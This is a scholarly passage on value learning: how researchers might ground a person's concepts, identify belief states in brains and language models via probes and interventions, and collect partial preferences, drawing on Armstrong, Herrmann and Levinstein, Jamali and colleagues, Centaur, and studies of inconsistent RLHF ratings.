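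Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, gives a more practical reason. He was objecting to arguments that advanced AI will be dangerous because it will be an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" means only that the intentional stance has predicted the system reliably, then all the evidence comes from situations in which no catastrophe occurred. That evidence doesn't show why the stance should still work in a very different situation, where it predicts a catastrophe. Shah argues that researchers need something else to support that prediction, such as knowledge of how the system works inside or of what kinds of system training tends to produce. Another participant replied that one could also require the interpretation to predict the system in new situations, but agreed that this takes further assumptions about how the system works.

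The same problem arises with Nora, whose friends have learned to predict her on ordinary Fridays at an ordinary hall. Steiner asked whether people would trust an AI with such a model of them to design an entirely new environment it expected them to like. Suppose it offered Nora a life in which doughnuts were harmless and dancing could not hurt her ankle. The friend who sees a careful woman and the friend who sees a pleasure-loving one might disagree completely about what she would do there, even if they had been right equally often before. If a researcher knew which states of her brain lead her to refuse a doughnut, and whether those states represent her health or something else, they would have some evidence about which friend to believe.

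## Testing whether an internal state represents something in the world

Suppose a state in Nora's brain becomes active each time she turns down a doughnut. It may represent her health, the price, her friends' opinion of her or a full stomach. To find out which, a researcher has to compare the state with things outside it. This is an example of what philosophers call the symbol grounding problem, the problem of explaining what makes an internal state or symbol refer to one thing in the world and not another.

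### Grounding as prediction

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong asks whether a particular symbol is well grounded for a particular concept. He thinks this is the useful question, and that much of the work on the general problem instead asks how symbols could have meaning in theory. By his definition, an internal variable X is a symbol for an outside variable x, in a set of environments E, if and only if knowing X lets one predict x well within E.

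He suggests measuring this with mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable provides about another. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a state in Nora's brain matches the weather 95 per cent of the time, with errors equally likely on wet and dry days. Before seeing the brain state, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about the day's weather. Seeing it reduces that uncertainty to 0.29 bits on average, so the mutual information is 0.71 bits.

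The definition includes a set of environments because disputes about understanding usually depend on which environments are considered. One person might claim that a thermostat has beliefs about temperature because its reading is right in a particular room. Another might object that the reading is wrong when the thermometer is left in the sun. Armstrong observes that people usually show a lack of understanding by pointing to an error, and researchers can look for such errors.

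*Syntax vs semantics: alarm better example than thermostat* (2019) gives a clearer example, comparing ways to detect an intruder in a greenhouse. A door alarm goes off when the door opens and breaks a circuit, so a burglar can avoid it by using a window, and the wind can set it off. A heat camera reacts to anything roughly the size and temperature of a person, so a bear may trigger it, and the right paint on the lens will stop it from working. A human guard who looks in now and then is much harder to fool, and a resourceful person who watches for intruders full-time is harder still. All of them will detect a naive burglar, but they differ in the range of environments in which their internal states match whether an intruder is present.

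A better detector can still do worse in some cases. For example, an intruder disguised as a table may fool the guard but not the camera. Armstrong adds that any computable detector, even a superintelligent one, must fail in some absurdly complicated environment, so in a sense no symbol is perfectly grounded.

Testing in more environments can also correct a researcher's idea of what a state refers to. The alarm's state matches the condition of the circuit in many more environments than it matches the presence of an intruder, so if it means anything, it means something closer to "circuit broken". A researcher might find a state in Nora that rises when she is near doughnuts and cakes, and label it "sugar". Giving her a doughnut made with artificial sweetener, and then a savoury sauce containing some sugar, would show whether "sweet taste" is a better label.

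One commenter objected that Armstrong assumes what he should explain, because he begins with variables. People can use a cup long before they have a word for it, and their understanding at that stage may not be much like an abstract symbol. This objection is reasonable against a theory of meaning, but it is weaker against Armstrong's modest purpose, provided that a researcher can find some measurable state that is active when the person deals with cups. If someone's understanding of cups consists of many separate habits of seeing and handling them, there may be no single state to test.

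### Concepts that go together

If someone trains a neural network to tell black cats from white dogs, its output could mean "cat" or "black". Armstrong argues that the question of which it means has no real meaning within the training pictures, because they contain no white cats or black dogs that would separate the two labels.

Armstrong calls the concepts that vary together with a given concept its web of connotations. Blackness is part of the web for "cat" in the training pictures but not in the wider world, where the web includes having paws and giving birth to live young. The web can also change. Fur is less closely tied to cats than it once was, and live birth would be too in a future Armstrong imagines, where most cats come from artificial wombs.

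This makes the task easier for most of Nora's judgements. When she imagines the interval on Friday, sugar and sweetness go together, so an AI that confused them would rarely misjudge what she wants that evening. The confusion becomes serious when the two no longer go together, as happens on a small scale with a new sweetener and may happen on a large scale in an unfamiliar world.

### Variables that fit anything

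Armstrong's definition applies once someone has chosen the two variables. *Finding the variables* (2019) explains why that choice needs rules. A researcher who can define the outside variable freely can make it match any internal state. For example, the researcher could list every state of a nearby waterfall that occurs while the guard's internal state "someone is in the greenhouse" is on, then define x as "the waterfall is in one of the listed states". x then matches the guard's state very well, even though the guard isn't thinking about water.

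Armstrong adapts this case from an argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The match between x and X comes entirely from the list, which gets longer with every moment the guard is on duty, while "a person is in the greenhouse" stays the same length. Armstrong therefore asks that the definition of x be simple and make sense without any knowledge of X.

The internal variable must also be something Nora feels or thinks. An AI with access to everything that reaches her senses could probably estimate the room's temperature much more accurately than she feels it. That estimate would be a function of her internal state and would match the temperature very well, but she would not feel or think it. Her own sense of heat is less accurate because a fever, anger or a walk in from the cold can distort it. A researcher who wants *her* concept of heat has to accept the worse match. Armstrong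 suggests looking at which parts of her brain respond when someone asks whether she feels hot, and which parts correspond to her answering "yes".

Some cases remain doubtful. With practice, Nora could learn to estimate temperature well and write her estimates down, and Armstrong would accept the trained estimate as a natural variable of hers. An untrained person asked to name a temperature may put the answer together on the spot, and it is unclear whether any such variable existed before the question. Armstrong also considers someone who has an accurate gut feeling about whom to trust but barely uses it. The feeling could be a separate variable or just an ingredient of the person's conscious opinion.

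Armstrong concludes that correlation is suitable for checking variables that a researcher has defined in some other way. If the researcher adjusts X or x to raise the correlation, a high correlation is no longer evidence that one represents the other.

### Information, use and error

If a brain state closely matches the weather, it carries information about the weather, but that isn't enough to make it a belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that nobody thinks smoke has beliefs, even though it carries information about fire, just as a thermometer carries information about temperature.

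In work on language models, Harding (2023) proposed three conditions for saying that a system's internal state represents something, and researchers can test for each. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use the state in the right way to perform its task, and the state must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the thing. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) summarise these conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*.

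The test for use is necessary because information can be present without playing a suitable part in a person's thinking. For example, nobody would look in Nora's retina for her belief about the rain outside, even though the light reaching her eyes carries at least as much information about the rain as any later stage of her visual system. Later processing cannot add information about the street.

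The test for error separates belief, which can be false, from information in the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict sense. For Dretske, a state can carry the information that it is raining only if it is raining.

Philosophers disagree about whether the test for error is needed. Harding included it because she wanted representation to explain a system's successes and misrepresentation to explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops it, arguing that neither explains anything alone. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for their purposes, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. These are good reasons not to require the test in a definition of representation. But a researcher studying Nora may find several states that represent the weather, and seeing what each one does when she is wrong helps a great deal in deciding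 which is her belief.

### Which state is the belief?

Suppose a researcher records two states in Nora's brain, A and B, each morning while she decides whether to take an umbrella. On 1,000 ordinary mornings, each state matches the weather 95 per cent of the time. Nora is nearly always right about the rain on such mornings, so the researcher can't tell from these data whether a state tracks the rain or her belief about it.

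The researcher then arranges 100 mornings on which Nora is mistaken. On some, she hears a recording of rain behind closed curtains when the street is dry. On others, a false forecast and good shutters hide a downpour. To check what she believes without looking at her brain, the researcher offers her a choice between a dollar if it is raining and a dollar if it isn't. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this standard method.

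| State | Matches the weather, ordinary mornings | Matches the weather, mistaken mornings | Matches Nora's belief, mistaken mornings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| B | 95% | 10 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

State A follows the weather even when Nora's opinion about it doesn't. Perhaps A responds to damp air, which doesn't affect her opinion. Only state B could be her belief that it is raining.

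A researcher could easily choose the wrong state. A matches the weather on 1,040 of the 1,100 mornings and B on 960, so a search for the best predictor of the weather would select A. Mutual information with the weather on the 100 mistaken mornings would not distinguish the two states, because an observer can reverse a state that is wrong 90 per cent of the time, which makes it as informative as one that is right 90 per cent of the time. If it rains on half of these mornings and errors are equally common in both directions, each state carries 0.53 bits. The difference appears only if the researcher uses the ordinary mornings to establish that "on" means rain, and keeps that reading for the mistaken ones.

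B might still represent the sound of rain, the forecast or Nora's plan to take an umbrella. The researcher can check the first two by including mornings when she hears the recording or reads the forecast but doesn't believe it, and the third by asking her about rain in a town she isn't going to visit. To test how B is used, the researcher can then stimulate it directly. If this makes Nora reach for her umbrella, bet on rain and tell a friend to bring a coat, B functions as a belief. If it only makes her hand move, B is more like an urge.

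### Neurons that track other people's beliefs

An experiment on single human neurons used false beliefs in a similar way, though mostly those of characters in stories. Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, worked with patients who were awake during surgery to implant deep brain stimulators, mostly for tremor or Parkinson's disease. On the way to their target, the surgeons' fine electrodes passed through part of the frontal lobe that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people.

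The patients heard short stories and answered a question about each. In one story, the listener and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and the listener moves the jar to a cupboard. The question is where Tom thinks the jar is. In another version, the listener opens the jar but doesn't move it, so Tom's belief about where it is remains true. A third version replaces Tom with a photograph taken before the jar was moved, and the question is where the jar is in the photograph.

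In the main task, Jamali and colleagues recorded from 212 neurons in 11 patients. They trained a decoder, a statistical rule that predicts the type of story from a neuron's firing while the patient hears the question. For 42 neurons, the decoder could distinguish questions about someone's belief from questions about physical things, with 83 per cent accuracy when it used these neurons together. For 49 neurons, it could distinguish whether the other person's belief was true or false, with 78 per cent accuracy for the group, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At the significance level they used, only about five of the 212 neurons would pass by chance.

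Several controls narrowed down what the 49 neurons were tracking. A decoder trained on the stories about beliefs did no better than chance on the stories about physical things, such as an out-of-date photograph. Those stories also involve a mismatch between the past and the present, so the neurons were probably not responding to mismatches in general. In another variation, Tom watches through the window as the jar moves, so his belief is true. Decoding was about as accurate as before, at 77 per cent, which suggests that the neurons tracked what Tom could know and not just what had happened to the jar.

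Jamali and colleagues recorded 112 further neurons in four more patients and also asked the patients about their own beliefs. The neurons that distinguished other people's true and false beliefs did not distinguish the patient's own (accuracy was 49 per cent, about chance), but a largely separate group of 31 neurons did.

This is strong evidence that the neurons' firing carries information about beliefs, but the evidence that the brain uses this information is more indirect. The decoder distinguished true from false beliefs 72 per cent of the time on trials that patients answered correctly, but only 56 per cent of the time on trials they got wrong. The firing is therefore related to the patients' performance, but the experiment did not test whether changing the firing would change their answers.

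The wrong answers also bear on the test for error. A patient who says that Tom will look in the cupboard has treated a false belief as a true one. If the neurons represented what the patient took Tom to believe, their activity on those trials should show the pattern for a true belief, and a decoder scored against the correct answer should do worse than chance. It did slightly better than chance, so the pattern may have been weak or absent rather than mistaken. This is only weak evidence, because patients can answer wrongly for many reasons, including mishearing the story.

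A researcher who wants to extract Nora's values needs to know what she believes more than whether it is true, and the decoder was less accurate at identifying the content of beliefs. It identified the kind of item Tom was thinking of, such as a food, a container or an animal, 64 per cent of the time, where chance was again 50. The patients' own beliefs matter most for extraction but were the hardest to study. Jamali and colleagues point out that nobody can hold a false belief while knowing it is false, so the patients had to imagine being wrong. A researcher can avoid this difficulty by actually deceiving Nora about the rain.

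In brain imaging studies, thinking about other people's beliefs consistently activates several regions, including the middle of the upper frontal lobe and where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, according to the meta-analysis *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*. Jamali's group later reconstructed the positions of their electrodes and found that most imaging results lay further forward than the recorded neurons. The correction did not change the decoding results, but the difference in location is a reason not to assume that the neurons and the images show the same process.

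Neuroscientists disagree about what successful decoding shows about representation. A sceptic can say that the decoder is the experimenter's tool and may combine signals that no part of the brain combines. A defender can reply that a simple decoder, such as the linear one in this experiment, only adds up weighted firing rates, and a neuron further along could do much the same. This reply shows that the brain *could* use the information in this form. Testing whether it does requires experiments that change the firing, which are much harder to do in people than recordings.

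### Probes for belief in language models

Such experiments are easy in machine learning, where researchers call a decoder a probe. As *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains, they take a network trained for one task, record its internal activations on many examples, and train a second classifier to predict some property of the examples from those activations. Training the probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the activations and the property. The probe's score also depends on which probe and examples the researchers choose.

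Herrmann and Levinstein compare studying a language model with studying a person. The model can't collect on a bet, and it does little except produce text. But researchers can read and change every number inside it, and restart it from the same state as often as they like.

Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. The probes were very accurate on their test sentences, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. It may have been only whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together.

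To guard against such mistakes, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

**Accuracy** means that the state should mostly be right on questions whose answers the model can be expected to have learned. Researchers can test this only on settled questions, where true claims also tend to be easy to check online and believed by most Westerners, so a probe that detected either of those properties instead of truth would also pass.

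**Coherence** requires that confidence in a sentence goes with doubt about its negation, that rephrasing makes no difference, and that the same reading works for combined sentences such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French". Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but confidence that it is even should go with doubt that it is odd. A probing method by Burns and colleagues relied mainly on coherence. It also broke down when Herrmann and Levinstein rephrased sentences with negations. They argue that too many other properties of sentences are coherent in the same way, including being believed by most Westerners.

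**Uniformity** means that the same way of reading the state should work across subjects, from cities to numbers to job candidates. The researcher in the rain example relied on this when using one reading of "on" throughout. Evidence from language models is somewhat discouraging, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false sentences in a model's activations could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement that may become easier to meet with better methods of finding features.

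**Use** requires the model's output to depend on the state as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. Marks and Tegmark made similar interventions on true-or-false questions. A full test is harder because true beliefs are as useful for deceiving someone as for informing them, so a researcher who doesn't know the model's goal can't say exactly how a changed belief should alter its output.

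Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has states that meet these standards. If none does, they think it would not be very useful to say that language models have beliefs.

Most of this applies to Nora, with some changes. Lewis's principle of Charity requires beliefs that are reasonable given the person's evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy instead, because truth is easier to test. But they compare choosing test questions to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where one starts with whether there are chairs in the room or whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. With Nora, too, a researcher should check accuracy on such plain matters and expect errors elsewhere, since her false beliefs are part of what the extraction has to find.

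Harding's tests show that a system represents something *in a given task*, and *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes the result much less general. If Nora believes that the hall closes at two, the same belief should help her catch the bus, answer a friend's question and decide whether to order another drink. A state that passed the tests only while she was looking at the timetable would be a poor candidate for that belief.

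### Does a learned model of people contain beliefs?

A researcher with a neural network that modelled Nora well could probe and alter it as freely as they could a language model, without needing access to her brain. They would still have to show that the network contained something like her beliefs.

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) present Centaur, a model of people in general. Centaur is a language model further trained on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments in plain language, with more than 10 million choices by more than 60,000 participants. It predicts the behaviour of participants outside its training data better than existing cognitive models do. Binz and colleagues also report that the further training brought its internal representations closer to human neural activity.

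*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a comment on Centaur, argues that it leads away from a unified theory of cognition, towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that if a score depends only on matching people's outputs, a system without human-like thinking can score as well as one with it. On this view, Centaur's creators assume a functionalism like Ku's and need to defend it. They can't do so by pointing out that neural networks resemble brains, because the two differ in fundamental ways.

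Binz and colleagues had already moderated their claim. The 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, opened by noting that no single model captured the whole human mind, and then introduced Centaur. The published article describes a model that predicts behaviour in many settings as a first step towards a unified theory, and includes a case study of how such a model can guide the development of theories. This claim is easier to defend, because if Centaur predicts choices that a psychological theory gets wrong, those choices have some regularity that the theory does not capture, whatever is happening inside Centaur.

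The result about neural activity partly answers the critics, because it concerns the model's internal states as well as its output. But it is only evidence that the brain and the model share information. Both will carry information about the last reward and the last choice if they follow the same experiment, and their states may correlate for that reason alone. Training on human choices increased the match, but this doesn't identify any state as a belief or show that the model uses it as one.

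Accurate prediction also has a more basic limit as a way to extract values. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that even if Centaur predicted every choice perfectly, its predictions would not determine people's rewards. Any help from such a model would have to come from its internal states, and Steiner's warning about training for prediction applies to those states.

A researcher could look for beliefs in Centaur by adapting the story about Tom. Suppose a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and has learned that the left one pays more often. Centaur reads a transcript of what has happened so far. The researcher trains a probe on ordinary transcripts to read "left pays more" from Centaur's activations, then adds a line to a new transcript stating that the experimenter has swapped the machines without the participant's knowledge. The probe's reading should stay "left"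 if the state represents the participant's belief, but switch to "right" if it represents the machines.

The state might also represent only that the participant chose left last time, which would often predict the next choice just as well. To rule this out, the transcript could include rounds in which the experimenter tells the participant to choose the right-hand machine, but nothing happens to change the participant's opinion of the machines. The researcher could then alter the state and see whether Centaur's predictions of the participant's next free choice, and of their answer when asked which machine pays more, change as they would if the participant's belief had changed.

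If no internal state passed the test, Centaur might still predict people very well from patterns in their choices that none of them would recognise as an opinion. If a state did pass, the researcher would have found what Centaur uses in place of a belief about slot machines, and could then check whether a belief about the last bus can be read in the same way.

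## Collecting a person's judgements

A researcher who knows what Nora believes and what her concepts refer to still has to find out which things she considers better or worse. Armstrong proposes collecting her partial preferences. A partial preference is a judgement, made within one of her mental models, that compares situations in one respect and holds everything else fixed.

### What a partial preference consists of

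In *Partial preferences and models*, Armstrong describes each possible world by the values of N variables. A partial model then has three parts:

- Y contains possible values of the foreground variables, the ones the person is thinking about.
- Z contains possible values of the background variables, which the person ignores for the moment.
- An addition rule combines any y in Y with any z in Z to give a complete world, written y + z.

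A partial preference consists of two foreground values, y⁺ and y⁻, and the judgement that

y⁺ + z is better than y⁻ + z, for every z in Z.

When Armstrong wonders whether to walk or run home, the background includes the GDP of Sweden and the distance of the Voyager 2 probe from Earth. These are irrelevant only while they stay within a normal range, since he would change his speed if the probe were about to hit him. Z therefore contains the person's expectations about the world. These are usually vague and often wrong, but that rarely matters. Someone who thinks malaria kills thousands of people can decide whether to run in the same way as someone who thinks it kills millions.

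Another of Armstrong's examples is "I don't want to go down that alley, lest I get mugged." Suppose Nora thinks this as she leaves the hall and looks at the short cut to the bus stop. In her partial model, only whether someone mugs her on the way varies, and she prefers the worlds in which nobody does. The weather, her ankle and the price of the bus ticket are in the background. So are the five minutes the alley would save her, because she isn't thinking about the time. If she then looks at her watch, she uses a second partial model, in which catching the bus is in the foreground and the alley is the better route.

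The definition leaves out how strongly she prefers one thing to the other, so the researcher also has to record a weight. The definition also separates her dislike of being mugged from her belief that muggers wait in alleys. If the belief is false, she still dislikes being mugged, but that dislike is no longer a reason to avoid the alley.

Armstrong later marked this definition as obsolete. A single pair of foreground values can't express a judgement such as "n + 1 people is better than n people", which compares a whole series of worlds. He first tried representing such judgements as orderings of worlds, but orderings allowed too many different structures. His replacement, in *Toy model piece 4: partial preferences re-re-visited*, uses a map *l* that pairs each world in some set with a different version of that world, and no two worlds with the same version. The judgement is that each world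 x in the set is better than l(x).

If Nora thinks that one more friend at the dance is always better, *l* takes an evening and removes one friend. Applying *l* repeatedly to an evening with five friends gives a chain that ends with Nora alone. Armstrong counts each step in such a chain as one unit, so five friends are three units better than two. Equal steps are convenient, but Nora never judged the steps to be equal. She may care a great deal about having at least one friend there and very little about having a fifth.

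### Getting from passing thoughts to a list

Very few of Nora's judgements are active at any moment. While choosing a route to the bus, she isn't thinking about music or politics, though she could answer a question about either. *One step hypotheticals* compares this to the knowledge of translators, who can retrieve much of what they know only when someone gives them words to translate.

Armstrong's procedure therefore starts with the judgements a person already has in mind and adds those she would form after a small prompt, which he calls a one-step hypothetical. The prompt could be a friend's question, an email or something on a television in the background. Nora only has to picture the situation and find one version of it better, and she doesn't have to answer. The researcher records the result as a number J(s, t), where s and t are the situations Nora compares. A positive number means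 she prefers s, and its size is the weight of that preference. Reversing the order reverses the sign, so if J(street, alley) is 6, J(alley, street) is −6. Most pairs of situations have no number, because she has never compared them. Armstrong admits that the weight is difficult to define, but the procedure needs only the weights' relative sizes.

Three restrictions are meant to keep the prompts from changing Nora. Each prompt must be short, all of them must fall within a short period such as a week, and each must be the first she receives in that period. The list therefore contains what she would think if the researcher began by asking about music, and what she would think if the researcher began with politics. No one can collect all these answers by asking her, because only one prompt can come first in that period. Armstrong's definition is a target for an AI to estimate from a model of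 Nora and whatever evidence it has, so the estimate's accuracy depends on the earlier steps.

A commenter doubted that reversing the order always reverses the sign, because someone may prefer an apple to an orange today and an orange to an apple tomorrow. Including the day, or what the person has eaten recently, in the description of the situation removes this contradiction. *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* describes a worse case, in which someone wants apples today and will want oranges tomorrow, but wrongly expects to still want apples. Asking them today about tomorrow's fruit would record this mistaken expectation as a preference. Armstrong considers this a strong practical argument for assessing preferences over time.

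Some prompts produce a chain of reasoning instead of one comparison. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of ten firefighters who could save a relic, said to be part of the True Cross, during the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them would die. Someone might answer at once that no object is worth a life, or that a relic millions have worshipped is worth ten lives. Either answer is a simple partial preference. Armstrong imagines giving a much longer answer. He values medieval objects, he cares about the people who would miss this one, he treats a 10 per cent chance of ten deaths as similar to one certain death, and he gives some weight to the fact that firefighters accept risks. He concludes that the relic isn't worth saving.

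On Armstrong's account, the researcher should record the ingredients of this reasoning and not treat its conclusion as a partial preference, because the conclusion doesn't exist in any single mental model. The rules for combining the ingredients, such as how to count a small chance of many deaths, are preferences about how to judge. Recording the ingredients is also useful in practice, because they would still apply if the chance of death fell to 1 per cent, while the bare conclusion "leave the relic" would give no guidance.

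Armstrong also gives less weight to judgements about extreme situations. Nora may have a firm opinion about what people would owe to conscious plants, but a conscious plant might no longer be a plant in the sense she has in mind. The researcher could lower the weight of her judgement or widen the uncertainty around it, and Armstrong says that several such methods would lead to the same result. With any of them, the reduction is the researcher's own normative assumption, and it may go against a conviction that Nora holds more firmly than any of her views about doughnuts.

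The last correction concerns false beliefs. In an example adapted from Armstrong, Nora wants to date the bandleader because she expects it to make her happy and respected. The researcher records her wishes to be happy and to be respected. If dating him would do neither, an AI with the finished set of values should steer her away from him. If a wish rests on a false belief that nothing else can replace, the researcher makes the wish conditional. For example, "Trees can think, so we must not cut them down" becomes a judgement about what to do if trees could think. The correction removes only factual errors, so if Nora were selfish and knew exactly what her selfishness did to others, it would stay in the list.

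This treatment of the bandleader assumes that happiness and respect are her only reasons. To check, the researcher could ask her to imagine that the relationship brought neither and see whether she still wanted it. If she did, the researcher would have another judgement to record. But Armstrong mentions that people often imagine lasting satisfaction from reaching a goal when the real feeling would soon fade, so Nora's answer to the second question could contain the same error as her answer to the first.

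### When the question supplies the answer

One reader asked Armstrong whether his hypotheticals reveal hidden preferences or force people to make a choice that they later defend. Armstrong answered that they do a bit of both. He expected the answers to contradict each other more than answers to everyday questions do, but not to be random, and he thought the pattern of which question led to which answer was informative. Another reader gave the simpler example of choosing between tea and coffee. He has no picture of either until someone asks which he wants. He then imagines both, perhaps a large coffee and a small tea, and chooses between them. Armstrong replied that general tastes and a liking for pleasure may still settle the choice.

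The political scientist Philip Converse found in the 1960s that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave largely unrelated answers. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person seems to have had no opinion to report. A constructed preference, by contrast, is a judgement that someone forms on the spot from whichever real considerations the question brings to mind. For example, people judge a treatment differently when told that 90 per cent of patients survive than when told that 10 per cent die.

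Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in the kind of ratings that companies use to train language models. One dataset contained 683 cases in which the same rater had scored two very similar items. In 136 of these, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and in 44 of those 136 the items were identical. One rater gave the same exchange, a greeting of "Hello" and the model's friendly reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement faults and one as a real but unsettled opinion.

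These proportions describe only cases already selected for inconsistency. The classification also depends on content. A large change in the score counts as a non-attitude if the item, like the greeting, gives people no plausible basis for a preference, and as construction if the item raises conflicting considerations. The finding that inconsistent ratings of bland content were all non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definitions of the categories.

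In a second dataset, 100 raters judged how harmful various requests were, including three pairs of requests that meant roughly the same thing in different words. Across 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by 15 points or less in 71 per cent of cases and by more than 30 in 17 per cent. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring the alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference, but the rater may instead have held a mistaken belief about reactors and not realised that the second request was dangerous. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

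Another line of research tests whether people know what they have just chosen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better AI response in each of 20 pairs. After some of the choices, participants saw the response they had picked and explained why it was better. On four trials per person, the page instead showed the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. In 91 per cent of these 200 trials, participants wrote their explanation without pointing out the switch. One participant chose a passage connecting Lucifer with the planet Venus, then received a muddled passage that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. In earlier experiments, people noticed 13 per cent of the switches when choosing between photographs of faces, and between a third and a half when the switches involved their own moral opinions.

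The figure of 91 per cent probably overstates how little people knew. An explanation counted as noticing only if it explicitly mentioned the switch, so a participant who complained that the displayed response was poor did not count. Some explanations fitted the response the participant had actually chosen, and 40 per cent of participants showed some awareness of the switches at some point. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, point out that people regularly notice when a waiter brings the wrong dish. They measured participants' pupils in a similar experiment and report evidence that some people detect a switch without mentioning it. Wu considers this unimportant for training language models, because the data are the same whether a person misses the switch or notices it and says nothing. The difference matters to someone who wants the judgement itself,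 since a person who noticed and kept quiet still has the original one.

The switched responses show that people can give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* suggests this may be because people learn what they like partly as an observer would, by watching what they do and making sense of it afterwards. In one experiment it cites, people tasted jams, chose a favourite and then justified choosing a different jam that the experimenters had secretly put in its place. If this explanation is right, Nora's statement that she loves doughnuts may partly be an inference from all those Fridays. She would then be doing inverse reinforcement learning on herself, and a researcher who treated her statement as independent of her behaviour would count the same evidence twice.

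Choosing may also change what people like, but this is less certain. The usual experiment asks people to rate some things, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe a flaw that Chen and Risen found in this design. Suppose Nora's ratings are imprecise, and she rates two bands at 6 although she slightly prefers the first. She will probably choose the first band and rate it higher next time, even if choosing has had no effect on her. Later studies have addressed this problem, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, conclude from them that choices change preferences mostly when the preferences were already weak or uncertain.

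None of this refutes Armstrong's definition, which doesn't require a judgement to be sitting in Nora's head before the question. It requires only that she would form it after a short prompt. The difficulty arises when several equally innocent prompts would lead her to form different ones. A researcher can learn something from how the answers differ. Suppose Nora hears a doughnut described as a treat on some occasions and as fried sugar on others:

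| Same description again | The other description | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Same answer | One judgement |
| Same answer | A different answer, each time | Two judgements, each with its own mental picture |
| Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Nothing, or a very small weight |

The middle row shows the typical framing effect, which is what someone with several partial models would produce. People who give one answer about three-quarters of the time fall between the second and third rows, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept this as a weak preference that a researcher can measure. The test misses people who are consistent but understand the question differently. If Nora always takes "healthy" to mean slim, her answers will be stable but will mislead anyone who means something else by the word.

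Repeating a question also carries a risk. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a hypothetical person who is asked, at different hours and in different words, what they would pay for a small violin. Their answers average around 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and change if the person hears that the violin is handmade. To use invented figures, suppose six morning answers average 4, four midday answers average 6 and two evening answers average 9. The mean of all twelve is 5.5, but counting the three times of day equally gives 6.3. The person's preferences about their own preferences might favour one of these averages, for instance if they distrust decisions they make late in the day.

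In practice, Armstrong thinks, the researcher could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted the later answers. A commenter asked why the later answers should be the tainted ones, since people generally expect an opinion to improve as they think about it. The first answer is closer to what Nora thought before the interview, but a later one may be closer to what she would stand by, so the choice depends on what the researcher wants. Armstrong's procedure is designed to capture the first answer, because he thinks a questioner can create more extreme preferences in someone the longer they interact. To make up for having so few answers, he suggests learning general habits, such as a liking for anything handmade, from how the person values other objects.

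### Reactions a person would rather lose

Nora may disagree with some of her strongest reactions. Philosophers use the word *alief* for an automatic response that can persist against a person's beliefs, like fear on a glass floor that one knows is safe. Armstrong treats aliefs as possible subconscious partial preferences and distinguishes them by the person's attitude to them. People don't want to lose their fear of touching a fire, but someone who is afraid of flying may wish they weren't. On an amusement park ride, people want to feel some fear, but not a crippling amount.

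If Nora is afraid of flying, the researcher should record the fear with its own weight and, separately, her wish to be rid of it. Deleting the fear would be a mistake even if she asked for that, because her next flight would still be unpleasant, and an AI that booked one without warning her would not be helping. Recording only the fear would be worse, since an AI might then arrange her life so that she never had to fly. With both recorded, it could look for a course on overcoming the fear. The next step, combining the judgements, settles how much the wish should lower the fear's weight.

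What Nora fears also matters. If she pictures a crash, her fear rests partly on a false belief about how often planes crash, and her judgement can be treated like the bandleader's. But many people with this fear know the statistics. Their judgement is about the experience of sitting in the plane, so there is no false belief to correct.

### How brains evaluate

Armstrong's procedure needs a weight for each judgement, and people's reports of how strongly they feel are not very reliable. If the brain has a single way of registering how good or bad something is, a researcher might measure the weights by observing it.

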